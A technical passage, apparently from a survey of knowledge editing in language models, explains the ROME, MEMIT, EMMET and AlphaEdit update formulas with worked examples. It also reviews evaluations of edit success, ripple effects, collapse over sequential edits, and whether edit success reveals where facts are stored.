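Another approach is to create a dedicated neuron. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes writing an association between two randomly chosen common tokens, A and B, into the neuron whose activation was weakest across a body of text. Where A occurred, B rose from 578th place in the model's predictions to first. Elsewhere B's rank barely changed, and the model's loss rose by a quarter of one percent. Because such a neuron hardly ever fires, its input weights in the first matrix must also be changed to make it respond to A. ROME leaves that matrix unchanged and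 relies on the activations the subject already produces.

### ROME step by step

To apply the formula to a language model, one needs a layer, a key and a value. To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, for example, Meng and colleagues would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a layer. They used layer 18 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, which lies in the range where causal tracing had found the strongest effects of MLP layers.
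2. Find the key. They run the model on short random texts that each end in "Space Needle", record the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the name, and average them.
3. Find the value. They search for a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token.
4. Insert the pair by adding the rank-one matrix to $W$.

The random texts in the second step matter because the words before a name affect the activations. Averaging keeps what the contexts have in common, much as marking several horses did in the image editor. The paper's main text describes 50 of these texts and its appendix describes 20. Leaving them out made the edits somewhat worse, but adding more or longer ones hardly helped. The output is exactly $v_*$ only when averaged over those texts. In any one sentence, the key will differ slightly from the average, so the correction will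 be slightly larger or smaller than intended.

The search in the third step uses gradient descent to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ln P_z(o_* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

where $z$ is the candidate value, $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place of the layer's output, $x_j$ is one of the random texts, $p$ is the prompt, and $o_*$ is "Paris". The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more likely. The second term, which also has an adjustable weight, penalises changes in how the model continues $p'$, a prompt of the form "Space Needle is a". This should stop the model from treating the Space Needle as something other than a landmark. The search takes at most 20 steps and changes no weights.

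The formula also uses $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 tokens in randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. They included every token, not just names, because the edited layer processes all of them. $C$ has an inverse only if the sample contains at least as many independent keys as there are neurons (6,400 here), so 100,000 tokens are normally enough.

The matrix $W$ has about 10.2 million weights. The update consists of a column of 1,600 numbers and a row of 6,400, and the whole procedure takes about two seconds on one GPU.

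The key is already fixed when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, so the edited layer returns the same new value whatever the rest of the prompt says about the Space Needle. That value has to carry the new city in a form that later layers will use for questions about location and ignore for other questions. The search tests this with only two kinds of prompt, one about the city and one about what the Space Needle is, so it doesn't check other properties, such as the tower's height.

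The key also makes the edit one-directional. Changing what the layer returns for "Space Needle" doesn't change what it returns for "Paris", so getting the model to include the Space Needle in answers about landmarks in Paris requires a second edit.

### MEMIT: many facts and several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, described by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands together. Let the columns of $K_1$ be the new keys and the columns of $R$ be the corrections they need. The update for one layer is

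$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}$$

This comes from dropping ROME's requirement that new pairs fit exactly. The method instead minimises the sum of their squared errors and the squared changes on the old keys. The scale of $C_0$ matters here because it sets how much the old keys count. For GPT-J, the researchers multiplied the average of $kk^{T}$ by 15,000, so a new fact counts as one key against 15,000 old ones. Raising this number protects the model's existing behaviour better but makes the new facts less likely to take effect.

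In the worked example, with $C_0$ equal to the old $C$, MEMIT changes the second row by (0.4, 0.8), which is 60% of the ROME update. The key (1, 1) now returns (1, 2.2) instead of (1, 3). For a single fact in a single layer, MEMIT always makes a scaled-down version of ROME's change, and the side effects shrink in the same proportion.

A batch of $u$ facts gives an update of rank at most $u$. The maximum rank of an update to $W$ in GPT-2 XL is 1,600, so an edit with several thousand facts can have full rank, even though each fact contributes only one column times one row.

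MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first searches for a vector $z$ that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream after the last of these layers, at the end of the subject's name. It then edits the layers in order, aiming to close one sixth of the gap between the current vector and $z$ at layer 3, one fifth of what remains at layer 4, and so on until layer 8, where it aims to close all of the rest. If the gap is 6 units and every edit succeeds, each layer adds 1. If layer 3 adds only 0.6, the remaining gap is 5.4 and the target for layer 4 is 1.08. MEMIT recomputes the keys after each edit because changing one layer alters the activations in later layers.

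Gupta and colleagues point out that spreading the change across layers and fitting it approximately rather than exactly are separate choices. One could spread a ROME edit over several layers or use MEMIT's formula in only one. When they restricted both methods to one layer and one fact at a time, the methods performed almost equally well in the models they tested.

They also derived an exact update for many facts, called EMMET:

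$$\Delta = R\,(K_1^{T}C_0^{-1}K_1)^{-1}K_1^{T}C_0^{-1}$$

With a single fact, this is the ROME formula. With several, the new keys must be linearly independent, since one key cannot return two different values. If keys are nearly parallel, the inverse becomes numerically unstable, and giving them very different values takes a very large change to the weights. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by adding 0.1 to the diagonal of the matrix in brackets. This makes EMMET algebraically identical to MEMIT's update for one layer with $C_0$ multiplied by 0.1. The stabilised method therefore also enforces the new facts only softly, which helps explain why its results were so similar to MEMIT's.

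### AlphaEdit: keeping changes away from old keys

ROME and MEMIT allow small changes on many old keys, and these can build up over a long series of edits. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to rule such changes out in advance. If every row of the change is perpendicular to every old key, the outputs for those keys cannot change at all. The method builds a projection matrix $P$ that removes from any row the part that overlaps with the old keys:

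1. Collect a large sample of old keys $K_0$ and compute $K_0K_0^{T}$.
2. Find its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions. Each has an eigenvalue that measures how much the old keys vary along it.
3. Keep only the directions with eigenvalues close to zero. If these are the columns of $\hat{U}$, then $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{T}$.

The update is then

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{T}P\,(K_pK_p^{T}P + K_1K_1^{T}P + I)^{-1}$$

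where $K_p$ holds the keys from earlier edits, which the method tries to leave undisturbed, and the identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on large changes. The projection depends only on the old keys, so one $P$ per layer serves for all later edits. Like MEMIT, AlphaEdit spreads its changes over several layers, which are layers 4 to 8 in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.

Suppose that in the worked example we protect the key (1, 0). The only direction perpendicular to it is that of (0, 1), so $P$ replaces the first entry of every row with zero. Without the penalty, the change that gives (1, 1) its new value is

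$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The penalty halves this change. The table gives the second number that each key returns under the different methods (the first number never changes):

| Method | Change to the second row | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| ROME | (0.67, 1.33) | 3 | 0.67 | 2.33 | −0.5 |
| MEMIT, one layer | (0.4, 0.8) | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
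| AlphaEdit without the penalty | (0, 2) | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |
| AlphaEdit with the penalty | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The protected key keeps its old value, but unprotected keys can change more than under ROME. Here the projected edit changes only neuron 2, because the protected key lies on neuron 1's axis. Usually the protected keys lie between the axes, so the edit changes many neurons.

Protection also makes an edit harder when the new key resembles a protected one. If the new key were (1, 0.1), only its small second entry would survive the projection. Moving its output by 2 would then take a change of (0, 20) to the second row, which would also move the output for the key (0, 1) by 20. With the penalty, the edit would achieve only about 1% of the requested change. A similar problem could arise when editing the Eiffel Tower's location while protecting other Paris monuments with similar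 keys.

In a real layer, the protection is only approximate. ROME needs $C$ to be invertible, which it is when the old keys vary at least a little in every direction. But then no direction is perpendicular to all of them, so the strict version of $P$ would be zero. Fang and colleagues therefore keep every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01. The old keys vary so little along these directions that their outputs barely change, but the proof that the outputs don't change at all applies only when the eigenvalues are exactly zero. The proof also doesn't cover keys missing from the sample.

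### Pairs of directions as units

Meng and colleagues contrast their linear view of memory with an "individual-neuron view" and describe memories as "rank-one slices of parameter space". In both views, $W$ is a sum of terms, each a column times a row. In the neuron view, each column is a neuron's output vector, and the row is zero except at that neuron. In the linear view, each column is the value for a subject, and the row picks out that subject's key from the others. The unit in the linear view is therefore a direction in activation space paired with a direction in the residual stream.

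ROME's edit does not depend on describing the activations in terms of neurons. Suppose we use another basis, replacing every key $k$ with $Mk$ and $W$ with $WM^{-1}$ for any invertible matrix $M$. The share $s(k)$ does not change, because $M$ cancels out, so the edit has the same effect on every input. The neurons still matter earlier in the layer, where the nonlinearity acts on each one separately and determines what key a subject gets, but after that the formula uses only how the keys overlap.

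Anyone who looks at the weights will find the same neurons, but not necessarily the same stored pairs, because many different sets of pairs can produce the same matrix. The identity matrix in the worked example could store (1, 0) and (0, 1) as keys that return themselves, or it could store (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the matrix would be identical. ROME avoids this ambiguity because the researcher chooses the subject and the new answer. Like distributed alignment search, it can therefore test an idea about a known subject, but it doesn't list the facts in a layer.

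Even the pairs that researchers insert themselves can be hard to separate afterwards. Subtracting the matrix that ROME added undoes the edit exactly. But in a MEMIT batch, each fact's row depends on all the other keys, so removing one fact's column and row leaves the other facts with slightly different updates from those they would have received without it. *TANSAR* (2026), which studies such memories with overlapping keys, treats exact deletion and a separate additive term for each edit as distinct properties of an editing method.

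## What edited models do: success rates and side effects

ROME's formula guarantees what one layer returns for one key, but not what text the model then generates. Researchers therefore test edited models both on the new fact and on facts that the edit should not change.

### One record from CounterFact

Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, to test ROME. A model normally gives such statements a low probability beforehand, so an editor gets little credit for answers the model would have given anyway. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow:

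| Measure | Example prompt | The edit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" | "Glasgow" is more probable than "Ankara" |
| Generalisation | "Gazi University is headquartered in" | "Glasgow" is more probable than "Ankara" |
| Specificity | "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in" | "Ankara" is more probable than "Glasgow" |
| Fluency | "The headquarters of Gazi University is surrounded by restaurants including" | (scored by how little the text repeats itself) |

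Each record has two paraphrases and ten neighbouring subjects, which share the original answer. Fluency is an average of the entropy of two-word and three-word sequences:

$$-\sum_k f(k) \log_2 f(k)$$

where $f(k)$ is the share of sequence $k$ in the text. Text that alternates between two word pairs scores 1, and text made of 64 different pairs scores 6.

The other three measures only compare the probabilities of two answers. If "Glasgow" has a probability of 3% and "Ankara" 2%, the edit counts as effective, even though the model will probably write something else.

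### Rank-one edits against neuron edits

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with other editors on 7,500 records in GPT-2 XL. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the first three measures, so it is low if any of them is low. Constrained fine-tuning limits how far each weight can move.

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 | 626.6 |
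| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 | 607.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 | 621.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 | 570.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 | 621.9 |

Fine-tuning inserted the facts but also changed the answers for many neighbours. Constrained fine-tuning changed fewer of those answers but failed on half the paraphrases. ROME did well on all three measures. The knowledge-neuron editor, which rewrites the output vectors of at most about ten neurons, barely improved on the unedited model and produced the most repetitive text.

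The neuron editor's low efficacy is weak evidence against neurons, because a poor choice of neurons should mainly reduce specificity, provided that the chosen neurons are active on the subject. In the earlier two-neuron example, changing either neuron alone gave the new key exactly the right value but disturbed the other keys more. The low efficacy probably comes from what the editor wrote and where. It added a multiple of the answer's token vector, whereas ROME searched for a vector that produces the answer after the later layers have processed it. Dai and colleagues had also designed their method for BERT, and the comparison used a reimplementation with default settings. A fairer comparison would give both editors ROME's vector and vary only the row. Chen and colleagues have since extended the comparison to learned features with an editor called FeatureEdit.

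Fifteen volunteers compared text from ROME with text from constrained fine-tuning for 50 inserted facts. They chose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as the fine-tuned model's text, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent. The automatic fluency scores did not reflect this difference, as they were almost equal for the two methods.

### One value for every question

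After a ROME edit made a model place the Louvre in Rome, the model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". The edited layer outputs its new value at "Louvre" regardless of the text that follows, so later attention layers that retrieve a location can pick up the strong signal for Rome, even when the prompt asks about someone else.

The value can also change what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to insert the claim that Microsoft developed the video game *Sonic Drift 2*. The model then described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office, even though ROME's search for a value penalises such changes. The larger GPT-J still described it as a game after the same edit.

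Editing two facts about one subject causes a related problem, because both edits have nearly the same key but need different values. MEMIT compromises. For one layer, with corrections $r_1$ and $r_2$ and the shared key $k$, its formula changes the output by

$$\frac{a}{1+2a}\,(r_1 + r_2), \qquad a = k^{T}C_0^{-1}k$$

At best, when $a$ is large, this is the average of the two corrections, so each is applied at half strength. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tests RoSE, a method meant to improve edits to the same subject. RoSE did better than AlphaEdit in short runs, but on Llama 3.1 8B its overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

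These failures are evidence against treating a rank-one piece as one fact. The piece holds whatever the layer returns for a subject, which can affect many facts. But the failures are also partly due to how the search chooses that value. A value that changed only along a direction used for questions about location could leave other properties intact, and a search with more kinds of prompts might find such a value.

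### When keys overlap

In a test on GPT-2, an edit that gave "cheese" a false origin had no effect on "fromage", the French word for cheese, but did affect some types of cheese. An edit to "cheddar" lowered the probability of the true origin more for "cheese" than for "cheddar".

The formula for side effects allows this because another key's share of the correction can exceed 1. In the two-neuron example, an edit to the key (1, 1) moves the output for (1, 2) by 1.67 times the intended correction. The spread also depends on which subject the researcher edits. An edit to (1, 1) passes a third of its correction to (1, 0), while an edit to (1, 0) passes all of its correction to (1, 1).

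How far an edit spreads depends on the model's activation patterns, which may not match the meanings of the words. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) also traces unwanted side effects to correlations between a model's internal representations.

Better editing can reduce the overlap but can't remove it. The edited layer in GPT-2 XL can hold at most 6,400 fully separate keys, and CounterFact alone has 20,391 subjects, so some subjects' rank-one pieces in that layer must affect other subjects. The same limit applies to the layer's 6,400 neurons.

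### Consequences that don't follow

After GPT-2 was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it did not consistently treat the tower as a famous one in Rome and no longer one in Paris. It completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum", and when prompted for the famous tower in Paris, it once wrote "Eiffel Tower. It's in Rome." Neither prompt named the Eiffel Tower, so the edit had no effect until the model wrote the name itself.

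Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested such consequences with about 5,000 edits. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The last column of the table follows from how ROME works:

| What they tested | Correct result after the edit | Does the prompt contain the edited key? |
|---|---|---|
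| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | No |
| Combination with facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | Yes, but the model must then recall a second fact |
| Combination with facts about another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | No |
| Other names for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson's siblings include Carminowe | No, because the name ends differently |
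| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | Yes |
| Other relations | Prince's mother is the same | Yes |

When the key is missing, a rank-one edit can affect the answer only through accidental overlap. In the last two rows, the key is present but the old answers should stay the same, and the new value may corrupt them. The second row is difficult because the model must retrieve Carminowe before it can recall his profession. If the name reaches the end of the prompt only in late layers, it may arrive after the layers that would have supplied the profession.

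Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models and found poor performance on most of these criteria. Larger models did better, and edits to frequently mentioned subjects caused more logical errors. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models generally do worse on questions that require more steps.

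Prompting succeeded because models could often work out the consequences of a new fact when it was available as text. The rank-one edit made the fact available only at the subject's name. This is strong evidence that such an edit doesn't fully install a fact. It is weaker evidence against rank-one storage, because the original model may also have learned "Prince's siblings" and "Tyka Nelson's siblings" from different texts and stored them separately. In that case, an editor that changes only one is changing a real unit, and the researcher has to find the others.

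*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes another approach, which is to train a model on stories that contain the new information and on questions that require reasoning with it. Performance on earlier edits fell only modestly over five successive batches, and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not fall. This method is not designed to confine a fact to one small change in the weights.

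### Letting the model finish its answer

Most editing studies supply part of the right answer during the test. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined this practice with 19,249 questions from ordinary question-answering datasets. Across six editors and three models, average success fell from about 96% under the usual test to 39% under realistic conditions.

They also changed the conditions one at a time. The table shows ROME's success on a sample of 3,000 questions in Llama 3 8B, with each change added to those above it:

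| Test | Success |
|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% |
| Put instructions before the question | 93.0% |
| Make the model continue from its own words | 85.1% |
| Judge the whole answer, not the share of matching tokens | 78.3% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% |

The third row removes "teacher forcing", in which the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens before checking the next one. Suppose an answer has three tokens and the model gets each right 80% of the time when the previous ones are correct. Its average score with teacher forcing is 80%, but without it the model would produce the whole answer only about 51% of the time.

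The success rate dropped most when the model generated text until it stopped on its own. The usual test cuts the output to the length of the right answer, so it excludes anything that follows. Edited models often gave the right name and then repeated it or added something false. ROME's search optimizes for the answer and has no term for the text after it. The new value also stays at the subject's position, where attention can read it again for every later token.

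Whether an edit works also depends on how it is worded. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, inserted facts as questions and answers, then gave the model a sentence to complete. About 70% of the edits that had seemed successful failed this test. For example, GPT-2 XL gave Martha Neumark's date of birth as 1904 when asked the question, but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

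These problems mostly come from how researchers choose and test the value, so they don't show that a rank-one change is too small. A search that included several wordings and rewarded the model for stopping could still produce a rank-one update.

### Long runs of edits

A single edit rarely damages a model's general abilities, but repeated edits can destroy them. Gupta and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J up to 1,000 times, each time editing a different subject. At first almost every new edit worked, but the models gradually forgot earlier edits and did worse on neighbouring facts. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model forget nearly everything and fail at simple language tasks.

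Some of these "disabling edits" also ruined a fresh model when the researchers applied them first, so accumulated damage was not the cause. They moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. A likely cause is a mistake in the original ROME code, which used two slightly different keys in the same formula. The formula's denominator, $(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*$, is always positive when both keys are the same, but it can come close to zero when they differ, which makes the update enormous. Yang and colleagues used a corrected version for this reason.

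No single MEMIT edit disabled the model in this way, and models edited with MEMIT forgot about a third as many facts, but they too broke down after about 1,400 edits applied one at a time. The decline looks worse in realistic tests. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 successive edits with ROME or MEMIT, models answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but still scored below 30%.

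Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, explain why a batch does better. AlphaEdit protects the keys of earlier edits, which makes it last longer than MEMIT, but both collapsed in Llama 3 8B after about 2,000 edits. Editing 10,000 facts in one batch still worked. Their solution is to calculate each new edit so that the total change $\Delta_t$ is always the same as if all the edits so far had been a single batch:

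$$\Delta_t = \Delta_{t-1} + (r_t - \Delta_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{T}A_t^{-1}, \qquad A_t = C_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_i^{T}$$

Here $r_t$ is the correction that the new key would need in the original model, and $\Delta_{t-1}k_t$ is what earlier edits already add to the output for that key. If $\Delta_{t-1}k_t$ is not subtracted, the formula still protects earlier keys but can add the same correction repeatedly. If $A_t$ also omits the earlier keys, the update does not depend on past edits.

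The simplest case has one neuron and one output. Suppose that every key is 1, every edit asks for an increase of 1 over the original output, and $C_0 = 1$. The total change to the weight is then:

| Edits | Ignoring earlier edits | Protecting earlier keys | Matching one batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 1.00 |

This is a worst case, since the keys are identical and the requested correction never shrinks. But Liu and colleagues proved that the same three patterns (linear growth, logarithmic growth and a fixed limit) bound the size of the weights whenever keys and corrections stay below some fixed size. In their measurements on real models, the methods came in the same order. Near a collapse, keys and corrections can grow along with the weights, which may be why the final failure is so sudden.

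### Where the best methods stand in 2026

The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT kept working through 10,000 single edits in Qwen3-8B:

| CounterFact edits | Success | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

Success here means that the new answer is the model's most probable output, a stricter standard than in the original CounterFact scores. The scores for unrelated facts need a baseline because they are low even for a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. On Llama 3 8B, such a method scored 21.6%, and the batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored 20.8% after 10,000 edits, so the edits did little further damage. On Qwen3-8B, the score fell from 11.3% to 8.8%, which suggests a larger loss.

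Keeping the weights stable also depends on limiting rounding errors. A faster implementation updated the previous result at each step instead of starting again from the original weights. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but accumulated rounding errors cut the faster version's success rate after 10,000 edits from 91.3% to 81.2%.

Models therefore collapse over long runs of edits mainly because of the editing method. Many rank-one edits of the same kind can coexist if the method fits them together. But the total change is then no longer low-rank in any useful sense, as in a large MEMIT batch, and each edit depends on all the others.

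Methods that keep new facts outside the weights have different weaknesses. GRACE stores them in a separate lookup table. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, it got every edited prompt right but only 13.8% of paraphrases, compared with 71.4% for the batch-equivalent AlphaEdit. Putting examples in the prompt got 51.2% of paraphrases right. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), a study of edited models that comply only on the surface, excludes external memories because they don't change what the weights represent.

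Other editing methods protect different properties of the weights. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that general abilities depend closely on a weight matrix's dominant singular directions, the directions along which it has its largest effects. Repeated edits gradually disrupted these directions, and protecting them preserved much of the models' ability in runs of up to 20,000 edits.

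MOSE, from *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation, instead of adding to them, so their overall size stays the same. It largely preserved general abilities where earlier methods damaged them. But *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that when the edits were passages of free text instead of short facts, MOSE reduced Qwen2.5-7B to near-zero accuracy on three language tasks within 500 edits. Growing weights are therefore probably not the only cause of collapse. ManiEdit's own method kept the model's accuracy close to the original over the same edits.

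A model can also have a part designed for editing. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes vectors that a model looks up for short sequences of words, and penalises large changes to vectors that many texts use. After 5,000 successive edits, the model kept more than 96% of its average score on six general tasks. The model's designers decided in advance where certain information would go, so an editor doesn't have to find it among overlapping keys.

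These long-run results don't measure how often the edited models would give a correct answer and then stop. Liu and colleagues' success rate is based on the most probable output for a prompt, and their general tests mostly require choosing between fixed answers. Running Yang and colleagues' test after 10,000 batch-equivalent edits would show whether models edited with the newer methods can answer correctly and then stop, or whether those methods have only solved the collapse.

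## Whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, and the edits worked. It is tempting to treat this success as confirmation: an edit to this layer changed the fact, so the fact was in this layer. That inference relies on three premises:

- The edit replaced the stored answer and did not just outweigh it.
- The same edit would have done worse in a layer that didn't store the fact.
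- The edit changed the fact itself and not only the answers to a few prompts.

The poor results on ripple effects cast doubt on whether these edits change a whole fact. The edits may not replace the original fact either, because every layer adds to the same residual stream and one layer can outweigh another. Suppose a model is asked where the Eiffel Tower is. Layer 10 adds 5 to the score of "Paris", and an edit makes layer 20 add 8 to the score of "Rome". The model now answers "Rome", but layer 10 still adds 5 to "Paris", and layer 20 may have played no part in the answer before the edit.

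### Edit success and tracing effects

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work better at the layers where tracing locates the fact. It used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J answered correctly. On average, tracing effects in GPT-J are largest in early to middle layers, which is why ROME edits layer 6 by default. But for many individual facts the effects peaked elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If a successful edit shows where a fact is stored, editing layer 6 should work better for facts whose tracing effects peak near it.

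The researchers edited each fact separately in nine different layers. They measured the tracing effect at a layer as the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers. They measured the edit's success with a rewrite score:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 2% to 99% scores 0.99.

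At layer 6, the correlation between the two measures was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where tracing effects were larger. In most other layers it was close to zero. A regression then showed how much of the variation in ROME's rewrite scores each factor could explain:

| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures in that layer, leaving little else for tracing to predict. This makes the regression less informative. But the high scores strengthen the case against inferring where a fact is stored from a successful edit, since an edit that works in almost any layer can't show which one held the fact.

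Hase and colleagues then tried five editing problems, in case knowing a fact's location helps with some other kind of change:

| Problem | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false answer likely |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer that the model gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact erasure | Make the right answer unlikely |
| Fact amplification | Make the right answer even more likely |
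| Fact forcing | Make the right answer likely although noise hides the subject |

They combined each problem with four editors: ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left much more unexplained than in the first test, but adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2%.

The link was strongest when fine-tuning was used for fact forcing, where tracing explained about 3% more of the variance, compared with about 1.5% in the other experiments. Fact forcing closely resembles causal tracing, since both involve recovering the right answer from a noisy prompt. The researchers attribute the stronger link to the noise, because the other problems varied the target answer and the direction of the change without strengthening the link. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer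 worked better than following the tracing results.

Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information that earlier or later layers add. "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," they write. They find this surprising because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model. But it fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

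Causal tracing measures where a model's internal states carry information about a fact, not where an edit would work best, and Hase and colleagues don't conclude that the method is wrong. Tracing also highlighted the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. The experiments covered short English prompts and two models with at most 6 billion weights, so the results could differ for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

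### Later evidence on choosing a layer

Work from 2026 mostly supports the finding that tracing is a poor guide for individual facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location with three differently worded prompts and found peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that the same layer is best for editing most facts, whatever their subject. Such a layer is probably a convenient place to intervene, so a successful edit there reveals little about where a particular fact is stored.

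Two studies found closer agreement in other kinds of models. In language models that also process audio, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports better edits at the layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The correlation between tracing effects and edit success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked in many layers with weak tracing effects. Three ways of locating facts agreed in Dream, so an unreliable tracing method doesn't explain the difference.

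These correlations compare layers, while the layer 6 test above compares facts within one layer. If middle layers generally carry more information about subjects and are also easier to edit, the two curves will match even if tracing can't distinguish a fact stored in layer 5 from one stored in layer 15.

*Through the Looking Glass* provides a more direct counterexample, an experiment that linked two random tokens. The edit worked at every depth tested, including layer zero. The model did not associate the tokens beforehand, so the edit's success could not depend on finding where the association was stored.

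### A direction that mixes two unrelated parts

As described earlier, a swap can change the answer by activating a pathway that the model wasn't using. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a small network that copies a number. It turns the input $x$ into three hidden units with activations $(x, 0, x)$ and calculates its output as

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

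Unit 1 varies with the input, but nothing reads it. Unit 2 could affect the output, but it is always zero. Only unit 3 carries the number to the output. Suppose we run the network on 1 and copy in some of the activations from a run on 5:

| What we copy | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

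Copying along the direction (1, 1, 0) spreads unit 1's difference of 4 over units 1 and 2, so unit 2 takes a value it never has in normal operation. This direction is as good as unit 3 if judged only by the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model completes a sentence about John and Mary with the name that has appeared only once. The model does this partly by tracking which name came first. Earlier work had found that MLP layer 8 contributed little to this task, but distributed alignment search (DAS) still found a direction among its neurons that seemed to carry the order of the names. The table shows how much of the right name's lead over the wrong one disappeared when the researchers copied in activations from a sentence with the names in the other order. A value above 100% means the wrong name leads on average.

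| What they copied | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 14% | 128% |

The "ignored part" of the MLP direction is the part that the layer's second matrix turns into zero. For the residual-stream direction, it is the part that three attention heads important to the task don't use to compute where they attend. Removing the ignored part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but made little difference to the residual-stream direction's effect. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, so the method can succeed even when the layer has learned nothing about names.

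### From copied activations to rank-one edits

The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. DAS found directions in MLP layers that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when the part of each direction that doesn't affect the layer's output was removed. Copying the layer's entire activation vector also had almost no effect.

These directions are closely related to ROME's edits. Let $W$ be the layer's second matrix and $x$ its neuron activations. Suppose we change the activations to $x - (v^{T}x)\,v$ for some vector $v$ of any length. The layer's output becomes

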